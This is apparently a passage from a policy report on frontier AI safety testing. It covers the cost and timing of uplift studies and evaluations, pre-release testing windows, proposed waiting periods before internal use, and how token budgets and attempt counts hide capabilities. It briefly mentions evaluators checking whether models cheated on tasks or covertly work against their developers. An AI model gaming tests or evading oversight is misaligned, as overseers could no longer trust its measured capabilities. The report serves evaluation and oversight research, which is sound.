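The laboratory study works out at about $12,400 per participant, but human studies can be far cheaper. *CentaurEval* (2025), a study of people working with coding agents, paid 45 expert participants about $40 each, or $1,800 in total, and spent $480 on software subscriptions. These figures exclude the researchers' time, and the study didn't test for a dangerous capability.

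Researchers disagree about whether uplift studies are expensive. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* assumes that an uplift study on biological weapons would be relatively cheap to develop because it needs no lengthy technical work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities, calls uplift studies expensive and methodologically challenging. The Active Site study supports the second view, at least for laboratory work. Its team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks began.

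Even so, the study cost less than LAB-Bench. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but according to the post, models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, after which the results are much less informative. Most of an uplift study's costs are fixed, so testing a second model with the same pool of participants adds relatively little to the total.

The author argues that the main barrier to more studies is a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can run the operations, more than a shortage of money. Studies of other threats will be harder still. For example, to test whether a model helps a team of experts design a new weapon, researchers would have to recruit the experts, define success at something nobody has done before and arrange stricter oversight.

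An expensive study is worth more if its results could change what people believe. METR's post says the laboratory result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged notably after they learned the results. The forecasters also saw one another's forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the convergence came from the study. The same forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future study with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so a different result could have raised their estimates considerably.

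Long agent tests take time even when they involve no participants. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, with six attempts at each task. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to choose the right tools for the model, restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, and check whether the model cheated. METR does not give a dollar cost.

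METR can't test every notable model at this pace, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those it hasn't measured. It says briefly that it tends to prioritise evaluations that people will use to assess risks from autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. It also warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

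### A budget of ten weeks

In an invented example, a developer has ten weeks of staff time and four possible tests. It values each test by multiplying the severity of the harm, the chance that the model has the capability, and the chance that the test would detect it.

| Test | Severity | Chance the capability is present | Chance of detection | Weeks | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology uplift study | 100 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 8.0 |
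| Biology question set | 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Cyber tasks | 40 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4 | 8.4 |
| Persuasion experiment | 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 4.8 |

The values of tests add up when they measure different capabilities, but the two biology tests measure the same one, so their combined value is less than the sum. If they miss independently, the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Together they detect the capability 86% of the time, for a value of 8.6.

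The uplift study is the best test of the most severe risk and the second most valuable test on the list, but it leaves only two weeks, which is enough time for just the question set. Running both takes nine weeks and has a value of 8.6. The best plan is to skip the uplift study and run the other three tests, which take exactly ten weeks and have a total value of 3.0 + 8.4 + 4.8 = 16.2.

Running the question set first wouldn't change this if the model failed it. The chance that the capability is present would drop to about 7%, so the uplift study would be worth about 5.8, while the cyber and persuasion tests would still be worth 13.2 together.

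If the developer instead puts the severity of a biological attack at 300, the two biology tests together are worth 25.8, while the plan without the uplift study is worth 22.2. The best plan is then to test only biology, leaving cyber and persuasion untested. The best plan changes at a severity of about 236, or if severity stays at 100 and the developer puts the chance that the capability is present at 24% or more. Reasonable experts could easily disagree by enough to change the plan.

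The budget also affects which tests are run. With two extra weeks, for a total of twelve, and the original severity of 100, the developer could run the uplift study and the cyber tasks for a value of 16.4. This is slightly more than the 16.2 from the selection that includes persuasion, so the developer would restore the uplift study and drop persuasion.

A reader who saw only the test results could badly misread these choices. They might think the developer that skipped the uplift study saw biology as a minor risk, when it gave biology the highest severity of the three. They might also think the developer that tested only biology was careless about cyberattacks, though both developers rated cyberattacks the same. To interpret either plan, the reader needs the weights: the severities, the probabilities, the detection rates and the number of weeks available. These are guesses, but an expert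 who saw them could say which one looks wrong.

### Do cheap tests crowd out expensive ones?

The best evidence on how cost affects the choice of tests covers public benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) picked five benchmarks from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported in their public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six contain 194,955 questions.

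The researchers then identified which of the capabilities and propensities named in the EU Code each question tests. They labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, compared three language models against those labels, and used the best one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full collection. Its agreement with the hand labels was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

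In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) and 31.2% tested reliability. A question could count towards several categories. Across all six benchmarks, 31 questions tested offensive cyber capabilities, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five tested autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or automate AI research.

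Prandi and colleagues also grouped the questions under the Code's four specified risks. They found that 88.2% related to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. The first figure overstates how much manipulation was tested, because it consists mostly of questions about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions tested manipulation, persuasion or deception directly. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and count only because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement.

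These figures show how little a reader can learn about severe risks from the usual public benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence of how developers divide their effort, because they count questions, and an eight-week uplift study adds none. The researchers excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks, and their six benchmarks include no SecureBio test, although their own survey lists SecureBio among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR, but argue that these aren't part of any standard system of public accountability. That is a good argument about disclosure, but the gap in actual testing may still be much smaller than the gap in the benchmarks.

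The study doesn't record what any test cost, and it attributes the pattern to historical concerns and methodological convenience. But we would expect the same pattern if evaluators covered whatever was cheap to test. They can write thousands of factual questions and have a computer grade the answers, but to find out whether a model can copy itself to another server, they have to build an environment in which it can try.

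The commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that agent tests are also skewed towards tasks a machine can score. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. METR found in earlier work that agents do worse on messier tasks, so a suite without such tasks can make a model look more useful than it is.

Long tasks are scarce even within this format. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Only 31 of these would take a skilled person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite. METR had measured human completion times for just five of the 31, compared with six of the earlier 14, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

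Cost is a likely reason why METR has not measured how long people take to complete 26 of its tasks. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Three successful attempts at each of the 26 tasks would take at least 624 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts.

The extra long tasks made METR's estimates more precise. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an upper bound 2.3 times as high, compared with 4.4 times under the old suite. But estimates for the next generation of models were soon very uncertain again. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the suite lacked tasks hard enough to show how much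 better the strongest models had become.

A further METR update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evidence on capabilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations. If they could do this well, tests might become much cheaper to build, but METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

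## How does the release schedule limit testing?

Even a developer that could afford every test would need time to run them. Many tests cannot start until the model is nearly finished, and competition keeps the time between then and the launch short. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that adds a month of testing could lose a large part of its lead.

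### What a deadline removes first

The AI Security Institute says that testing rigorously on tight timelines is a key challenge, particularly before deployment. It estimates that its quick automated tests take one or two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. A middle tier of testing, with custom elicitation and some expert red-teaming, takes about as long. By these estimates, an evaluator with one week could just about finish the automated tests. The estimates are early and describe an ideal, so the institute's current pace may differ.

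When time is short, developers drop human studies first. A developer with a month until launch can't run an eight-week laboratory study like Active Site's. It can cite a study of an older model instead, but that result is less reassuring the stronger the new model is.

A tight release schedule can also limit the testing of fine-tuned versions. To find out what a model could do if someone retrained it, evaluators have to assemble a specialised dataset, train a copy of the model on it and test the copy. They can prepare the dataset in advance, but they can't start the training or the tests until the model exists.

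Evaluators may also cut repeat runs, which matter most for abilities that a model shows only occasionally. For example, Gekker and colleagues used a threshold of success in 10% of attempts for their network attack. If attempts are independent, a model exactly at that threshold has a 53% chance of failing all of six attempts, the number METR makes at each task, but only a 4% chance of failing all of 30. A deadline restricts repeat runs less if evaluators have enough computing power to do them in parallel.

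A release schedule can cut the time for interpreting results without cutting any tests, so the loss is easy to overlook. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public statements about access, gives the dates for OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. METR got o1-preview on 3 September and stopped testing on 9 September, and OpenAI launched the model on 12 September. That left three days to work out whether a low score meant a weak model or poor elicitation, and to change the launch plan if necessary. STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, includes an item on time for interpretation.

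### The 2025 report on OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper contrasted six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3. People involved in the process said that tests were less thorough and resources were insufficient, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week.

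The Financial Times also found that OpenAI had run its most expensive misuse tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI had committed to these specialised tests, which check for dangers such as help with biological weapons and need custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentioned a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models.

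Much of this account depends on people the newspaper did not name, including the current tester who called the shorter schedule "reckless", the sources who explained OpenAI's motive, and a former technical employee who criticised the company for testing unfinished versions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke under his own name, but his remarks in City AM don't confirm how long anyone had to test o3. He said only that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do and that they were all in a rush. Readers can check the gap in the o3-mini report without relying on any source.

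OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that the company followed best practices and documented them openly.

Automation can shorten testing that uses question sets or agent tasks with a clear success criterion. It does not shorten studies in which novices learn laboratory work, and it only partly shortens tests of fine-tuned models, because someone still has to build the dataset and judge whether the training worked. The reply therefore explains how OpenAI could run the same automated tests in less time, but not why there were no results for fine-tuned versions of newer models.

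The documents on o3 partly support the newspaper. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR's report says "only three weeks". Both periods are far shorter than six months, but longer than "less than a week". The comparison with GPT-4 is also imprecise. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before it released GPT-4, but the GPT-4 system card doesn't say how long each expert had the model. Some testing periods were already short before April 2025, as METR spent six days on o1-preview in September 2024.

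OpenAI has also delayed a launch to allow more tests. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reports that he wanted additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and did not know how long they would take. This was the model's second postponement. The case for waiting is unusually strong with open weights because a developer cannot take back downloaded copies.

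### Tests on unfinished versions

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. Developers often give evaluators a checkpoint while training continues, because evaluators would have very little time to test the model if they waited for the final version. The former employee in the Financial Times report called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

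Whether the difference between the tested checkpoint and the released model matters depends on what the developer does after saving the checkpoint. A few days of training to adjust the model's tone probably won't improve its knowledge of virology. But more training on programming or long agent tasks could raise its cyber ability, making the checkpoint's score too low. The claim that the two are "nearly identical" would be much easier to assess if the developer also said what training came after the checkpoint.

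The best version to test also depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators want the most capable version with the fewest refusals when testing capabilities, which may be an unreleased one, and exactly the version users will get when testing safeguards. OpenAI gave its GPT-4o red-teamers snapshots with different amounts of training and safety work from early March 2024 until late June, about six weeks after the launch. This gave them months to test the model, but a finding about a March snapshot might no longer have been true in May.

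A developer can check whether old results still hold by repeating some of the tests on the final model, but a small repeat can miss real changes. Suppose evaluators give each version a separate random sample of 40 tasks, and both versions can solve half of all tasks of that kind. Chance could produce a gap of 20 percentage points between the scores, so the evaluators could not tell a real improvement of that size from noise. With 400 tasks each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points. Giving both versions the same tasks would also reduce the noise.

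### How long outside evaluators have had since

The table below covers models released from February 2025 onward. All rows except the last come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which a language model researched and a person spot-checked. The last row comes from SecureBio's statement about Astra, which NPR reported. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers. "Undisclosed" means that the developer's system card omits the information. A dash means that the compilation or news report doesn't include the information, though the original documents may include it.

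| Model and release | Evaluator | Time allowed | Version supplied | Limit on the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | – | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Pre-release checkpoint | – |
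| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Early snapshot | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Pre-release checkpoint | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | – | – |
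| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Undisclosed | Two checkpoints | Gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days of an agreed 5 | Pre-release version | Reduced its scope |

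The compilation clearly records what kind of access evaluators had for only one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. For "a number of weeks", its outside testers had "black-box" access, meaning that they could send prompts and read answers but not inspect the model's internals. For the other models, the compilation doesn't make clear whether evaluators could remove safeguards or fine-tune the model. This matters because a week with those powers may well be more useful than a month without them.

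The time external testers get with a model has both risen and fallen between releases. METR had one week with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, three weeks with GPT-5, after the Financial Times report, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 but only three working days with its successor. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround". These figures may be unrepresentative because they cover only models whose testing time was published.

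Most of these windows are well below 20 business days. AEF-1, a 2025 standard, says evaluators often need that long to assess a substantially novel system, and the EU Code treats it as appropriate for most evaluations. The window for GPT-5 came closest, with METR receiving the model four weeks before release. OpenAI had six days to act on METR's preliminary results.

A short schedule can change the type of result an evaluation produces, as well as its precision. Apollo received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment at that stage. A hurried evaluation might have produced a reassuring number that readers would have taken seriously. Declining to give one was more informative, but only because the system card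 reported the decision.

### A fixed wait before internal use

Tests before public release can come too late, because developers use new models internally, sometimes for months, before releasing them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that internal use could pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model's weights could do so because someone might steal them. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later.

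annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum wait that starts earlier. A legislature would set a number of calendar days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Whenever a developer wanted to use a checkpoint internally, it would first send an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. Until the wait was over, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing.

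The hash ties the wait to one version of the model. If the developer trains the model further, the weights and the hash change, and the new version needs its own wait. A developer therefore could not test one checkpoint and then use a later one on the grounds that the two were nearly identical.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period. It would apply only above a minimum capability level, so that harmless models were exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed its model was not covered would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could allow one named checkpoint to be released early to deal with a specific incident, for instance if a patched model could counter one already causing damage. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke that permission.

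Training could continue during the wait. annawang rejects a stricter version that would also block the training of the next checkpoint, for two reasons. It would give developers an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and capabilities might jump when training resumed because methods would have kept improving during the pause.

The coverage rule looks like the hardest part to enforce. A developer has to test a checkpoint to find out whether it is substantially more capable, and those early tests have the usual elicitation problems. A developer that tests lightly could conclude in good faith that its model isn't covered.

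### What a wait would cost

The direct effect of a waiting period is that staff work with an older model. If a developer files a new checkpoint every week and the wait is 10 days, the newest one its staff can use is between 10 and 17 days old. With a 90-day wait, it is between 90 and 97 days old. A two-week lag is probably a minor nuisance for most engineers, but three months is a large part of the lead that Amodei says American companies have over one another.

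A rule related to annawang's is now getting a small real-world trial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined possible legislation that included testing requirements and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Anthropic would adopt a 14-day wait. Amodei mainly aims to slow the cycle in which models build better models. His wait blocks only research that uses the new model to improve future ones, while annawang's blocks everything except safety testing.

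*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of Amodei's proposal using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use during the wait, and it is only slightly behind the new one.

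Gould and Bostock present this as a weakness, since Amodei hoped that pacing would buy a year or two. The same result is encouraging for someone who mainly wants time for tests, because evaluators would get 60 days with every new frontier model and the total delay to progress would be about four months. But the figures come from a simulation of a process nobody has observed, so they are better as a rough guide to scale than as a forecast.

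Companies can also lose sales when tests delay a release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called Anthropic's postponed internal and commercial launches "costly delays", though he gave no figure there. A company has a reason to avoid such costs if its rivals don't face them too, which is an argument for a legal minimum for testing.

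*Beware delaying public deployment* raises a different concern. If a safety rule delays only the public release, the models available to the public fall further behind the developer's own, and fewer people can discover what the newest models do. It tentatively recommends delaying public release only when the developer also slows development and internal use. A delay before internal use avoids most of this problem.

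In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes requiring a model to be public for at least 90 days before its developer uses it to help build a successor. Ordinary users would then find problems that testers missed. However, the 90 days would start only at release, so a developer in a hurry to use its model for research would have a new reason to cut pre-release tests.

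### Do calendar days measure effort?

Ten calendar days contain six to eight working days, which is enough for the AI Security Institute's automated tests and perhaps for one of METR's time-horizon evaluations. A laboratory uplift study takes far longer, though one could fit into ninety days if the team had prepared it in advance.

A rule that counted only calendar days would also not measure how much testing was done. For example, two developers could both comply by waiting 10 days. One might have 20 people testing throughout, make 30 attempts at each task and fine-tune a copy of the model, while the other might only run a question set over a weekend.

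Time is easier to audit than effort, because an auditor can count days, while a developer can fairly easily inflate a total of staff hours. With annawang's hash, an outsider can establish when the wait began and which version it applied to. Anthropic's voluntary arrangement lacks this check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is scathing about Anthropic's motives, objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as exempt safety research. It makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run, because nobody outside the company saw the original date.

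Some problems also take time to appear, no matter how many people are testing. annawang expects more capable models to have faults that short tests rarely expose, such as those that arise when many copies work together or one copy works on a long task, and therefore suggests a longer wait. During limited internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI found failures that its tests before deployment had missed. This supports a longer wait, but it also shows a problem with banning ordinary internal use during that time, because testers would have to imitate real work closely enough to trigger the same failures.

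annawang mentions a wait that ends when the developer meets some condition, as an alternative to a fixed period. A rule could combine the two, with a minimum number of days and a minimum amount of testing, such as a set number of attempts per task and at least one fine-tuned version. The wait would then prevent a rush, and the list would prevent an idle wait. Someone would have to keep the list up to date, though, or developers would keep running tests that had stopped being informative.

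Evaluators who work inside a company for months depend less on any single launch date. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a team of six from Apollo Research that will spend four months at OpenAI. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may not achieve much if evaluators don't get enough access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

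## How do gaps arise between assessed and actual capabilities?

A developer short of money or time still publishes scores, and readers tend to take them as a measure of what the model can do. The scores can mislead for four reasons. Evaluators may not have tested the capability at all. They may have tested it without drawing out the model's full ability. They may have made too few attempts to see something the model does only occasionally. Or they may have tested a version or setting different from the one people use. Readers need different information to detect each gap.

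### Capabilities that nobody tests

When a capability isn't tested, a report has no score for it, so readers have to notice the gap themselves. This is fairly easy when a whole domain is missing, like chemistry in the hypothetical Heron report, but much harder within a domain. Coefficient Giving points out that Cybench, a set of security challenges that the British and American government institutes have used in pre-release tests, measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber ability. Cybench doesn't directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown vulnerabilities. A reader who sees its results under the heading "cybersecurity" could easily think that evaluators had tested for that ability and not found it.

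To detect this gap, readers need a list of the specific capabilities, not just the domains, that the developer considered but did not test, and the reasons for leaving them out. METR (2026) gives this kind of information in one sentence of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR focused more on the model's capabilities than on its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), because METR thinks capability is the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. Readers then know not to treat the evaluation as strong evidence about alignment, and those who disagree with the priority know which claim to dispute.

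A test of one capability can establish an upper limit on another only if the second requires the first, as writing ransomware requires writing working code. In the earlier budget example, the developer that tested only biology learned nothing about persuasion.

### Ability that evaluators fail to draw out

In 2024 METR wrote guidelines that sort a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. A little extra training or a corrected line of code removes spurious failures, such as the model refusing on ethical grounds or a bug cutting off the task instructions. METR advised evaluators to fix all of these or count the attempts as successes. Other failures seem to be real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, and METR advised evaluators to try to reduce them on practice tasks before the final test. METR also described trade-offs, where a habit helps on some tasks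 and hurts on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of budget before it finishes.

METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. But the sorting explains why two competent teams can get different scores from the same model. One team might count a refusal as a failure, while the other removes the refusal and finds that the model can do the task.

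The best measurements of weak elicitation concern how much computation a model may use on a task. Evaluators usually set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual, and added results for two cybersecurity benchmarks. McFadyen works at the AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers deliberately used simple methods, letting each model work for longer, replace old parts of its history with a summary, and submit an answer more than once.

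| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Expanded budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

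The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gains on the software benchmarks depend on the starting token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Evaluators who allow only 1 million tokens therefore miss a gain that those who allow 7 million mostly have. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running its code.

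Token limits have a large effect on cybersecurity results. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and some needed as many as 50 million. AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the strongest models, this estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

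A fixed token budget is especially likely to hide an agent's ability on long tasks. AISI found that the computation an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent may need thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A budget large enough for a full attempt at short tasks therefore runs out when the agent has barely started the long ones. One of AISI's simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish, and no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

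These estimates are rough. AISI notes that its figures for long tasks rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human completion times for comparison. AISI had good reason to use the limit of 2.5 million tokens, which it calls relatively low, because a common limit makes it possible to compare models. But readers may underestimate a model if they take a figure meant for comparison as the most the model can do.

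AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, illustrates how the token budget could affect a safety decision. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens might succeed in 30% with 50 million. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which would be about five in this example. If the threshold were 10%, like the one Gekker and colleagues chose for their network attack, an evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would report a success rate of half the threshold, although the model would cross it at just under 4 million.

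A token budget that was large enough for testing last year's model may be too small for this year's. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed results much, because models lost track of long tasks and couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular found that newer models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Tests with limited budgets therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones, and the newer models are the ones developers are deciding whether to release. Limited budgets also make progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

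A single attempt is affordable even with a larger token budget. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none cost more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. Irregular proposes that evaluators track the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This should be high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, fall as the budget grows, and rise again once extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit for evaluating the threat from attackers who want value for money. It is too low for a threat model that includes a state, which might pay far more for one success.

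To detect weak elicitation, a reader needs to know the token limit, the tools, any extra training and how the evaluators handled refusals. The most useful fact is whether the score was still rising when testing stopped, because if it was, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. In its study of two simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau, and getting these gains required no special technical skill.

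### Too few attempts

Evaluations can miss abilities that show up only occasionally. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 2% success rate has an 82% chance of failing all 10 attempts in an evaluation, so the evaluators would most likely record a score of zero. A user who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

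The same formula shows how little a run of failures rules out. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the rate at which an unbroken run of failures would happen only 5% of the time.

| Attempts, all failed | Chance of this if the true rate is 2% | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 30 | 55% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 13% | 3% |
| 149 | 5% | 2% |

When a model fails all of 30 or more attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, well above the 10% threshold in the network example. An evaluator would need at least 29 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the model was below that threshold. The evaluator would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the 2% model. At AISI's average of $10 a run,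 those attempts would cost about $1,500 for one task and more than $100,000 for a suite of 71, the number of cyber challenges in McFadyen and colleagues' study.

Evaluators usually spread their attempts over many tasks, with only a few on each. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts at each task under each condition. This gives a good estimate of the average success rate, which is what matters for comparing two models, but a poor estimate for any single task. If all five attempts at a task fail, the upper bound on its success rate is still 45%. A single task's success rate matters more than the average if that task is the hard step in a plausible attack.

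Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose there are 50 ways to phrase a dangerous request, and a model always helps with one of them and never with the others. Its average success rate across the phrasings is 2%. An evaluator who picks one phrasing at random and repeats it 100 times has a 98% chance of seeing no success, whereas 100 independent attempts with the same average success rate would have a 13% chance. Users phrase requests in many ways, so one of them is likely to use the phrasing that works. A large number of failed attempts is therefore reassuring only if the evaluators varied them.

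But the calculation overstates the danger when a user can't tell which attempt worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 without it. An attacker who breaks into a server knows at once, but a novice who follows 100 different laboratory protocols may need weeks to find out which one was right, and could be arrested long before then.

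One well-documented success shows that a model can do a task, but a handful of failures shows very little. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. To interpret a result, readers need to know how many attempts were made at each task, how many succeeded and how the attempts differed. Without these details, they can't distinguish a 0% success rate over 10 attempts from one over 1,000.

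### A different version or setting

Evaluators may test an unfinished checkpoint, and later training can change what the model does. Even if they test the final model, their harness may differ from the one users have. A harness is the software around a model that passes it instructions, lets it use tools and controls how much of its earlier work is available to it.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, shows how much a harness can affect a model's score. The model plays simple turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was surprised by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol played. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped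 the oldest moves as the record of the game grew.

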